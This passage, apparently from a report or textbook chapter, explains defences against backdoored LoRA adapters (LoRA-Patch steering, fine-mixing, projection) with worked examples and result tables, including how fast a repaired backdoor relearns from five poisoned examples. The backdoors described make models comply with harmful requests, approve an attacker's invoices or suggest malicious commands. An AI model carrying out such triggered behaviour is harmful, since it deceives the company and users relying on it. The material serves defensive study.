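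If a detector flags an adapter, the company can stop using it or try to repair it. One repair method leaves the adapter's file unchanged and corrects the model's activations as it runs. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed such a correction for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the trusted base model and subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. The difference is a refusal direction, which represents how the model distinguishes requests it should refuse. They then repeated this with the adapter attached. On Llama 3.1 8B, a clean adapter turned this direction slightly, and five backdoored adapters turned it much further.

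In two dimensions, suppose the base's refusal direction is (1, 0) and the adapted model's is (0.8, 0.6). The part of the second that doesn't lie along the first is (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. The patch adds 1.1 times the base's direction and 0.6 times this remainder:

1.1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.1, 0.6)

It adds a vector like this at each of the model's last eight layers, whether or not the input contains a trigger. Building the patch takes less than 20 seconds.

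The researchers tested it on adapters trained for school mathematics (GSM8K) and for common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). The table gives the average attack success rate over five kinds of backdoor.

| Base model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Common sense, before | Common sense, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
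| Mistral 7B | 78% | 50% | 79% | 71% |

The patch lowered ordinary accuracy by about one to two points on mathematics and hardly changed it on common sense. It is a clear improvement on three older defences, which barely reduced attack success on the mathematics adapters. But a backdoor that works 39 per cent of the time is still dangerous, and the patch made little difference with Mistral's common-sense adapters.

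The patch was weaker against an attacker who had trained the adapter with this defence in mind. On Llama 3 8B, it removed about a fifth of that attacker's success on average, compared with more than half for other attackers. The patch would also be a poor choice for the company's finance assistant, because it strengthens the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a request to approve an invoice doesn't look harmful.

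Such gaps seem to be common. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of a model's development and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Editing the adapter's weights

Another approach, fine-mixing, blends the backdoored weights with clean pretrained ones. When Sun and colleagues tested it on a Llama-2-7B adapter that judged film reviews, it cut attack success from 100 to 7.2 per cent and left ordinary accuracy at 96.1 per cent. They used one kind of trigger, a fixed sentence, and assumed that the defender had 2,500 clean positive reviews and 2,500 clean negative ones.

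Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied projection, which removes one direction from everything the adapter can add. Let u be a column of length 1 that points in the direction of the trigger's effect. The repaired matrix is

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

Suppose an adapter has B = [3 0; 0 1]. Its first column, (3, 0), adds approval when the attacker's supplier appears, and its second, (0, 1), does useful work. With u = (1, 0), the repaired matrix is [0 0; 0 1], which no longer adds approval and leaves the useful column unchanged.

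Malicious and ordinary behaviour are harder to separate in a real adapter. In one of Fu and Gao's adapters, an average of more than half of the trigger's main effect lay along the direction that the adapter used most for ordinary inputs.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Fu and Gao added polite endings such as "thank you" to ordinary requests and measured how the adapter's output shifted. It shifted mainly in a direction close to the one they found with real triggers, because the adapter's strongest direction dominated its response to almost any extra text. Projection therefore removes much of whatever the adapter does most strongly, which in this case included the backdoor.

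In their main test, Fu and Gao used a rank-8 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B that made the model suggest a malicious command. Across 240 requests with varied triggers, projection cut attack success from 60.4 per cent to zero. Attack success also fell to zero in five of the six other configurations, which included models with up to seven billion parameters. The exception was Spark-X2.6-4B, where it fell only from 17.5 to 16.2 per cent. Fu and Gao predict from their analysis that removing one direction will fail when the adapter has spread the backdoor over several directions of similar strength.

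### Whether the backdoor is really gone

Fu and Gao then tested how easily the backdoor came back. They merged the repaired adapter into the base, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They did the same with models that had never contained the backdoor. An epoch is one pass through the five examples.

| Starting model | Attack success before training | After one epoch | After two epochs |
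|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter repaired by projection | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean base without an adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Adapter repaired by Fu and Gao's new method | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The repaired model relearned the backdoor in one epoch, while the clean base model needed two to learn it. Projection had therefore stopped the behaviour without removing everything the adapter had learned about it.

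The jump from 0 to 100 per cent makes the practical problem look larger than it is, because the five extra examples contained the attack. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would bring the backdoor back. Someone who can train the company's model on poisoned examples can also put a backdoor into a clean base, which took only one more epoch here. The result matters most to a company that repairs an adapter and then keeps training it on data that could include more of the same poisoned examples.

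The new method removes six directions on both the input and output sides of the adapter, then adds directions from a clean adapter. The 25 per cent in the table comes from only 12 prompts. On a larger test with 50 prompts and three training runs, the rate was 43 per cent, about the same as for the ordinary clean adapter. By the third epoch, every model in the table had reached 100 per cent.

Fu and Gao report that LoRA-Patch also rebounded to 100 per cent after one epoch. However, they implemented it as an edit to B, whereas Huo and colleagues leave the adapter's weights unchanged and add vectors while the model runs. Fu and Gao's result is therefore better evidence about a related weight edit than about the original patch. Because the original patch leaves the backdoor in the file, anyone who loads the adapter without the patch gets the backdoor at full strength.

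Fu and Gao could remove the backdoor completely by setting B to zero, which is the same as not using the adapter. The company would then have to replace the adapter's useful behaviour. Fu and Gao trained a clean adapter on 1,000 examples in about nine minutes, using a half-billion-parameter model. Training would take longer on the company's base model, but if the company has training data it trusts, it should probably train a new finance adapter instead of repairing the suspect one.
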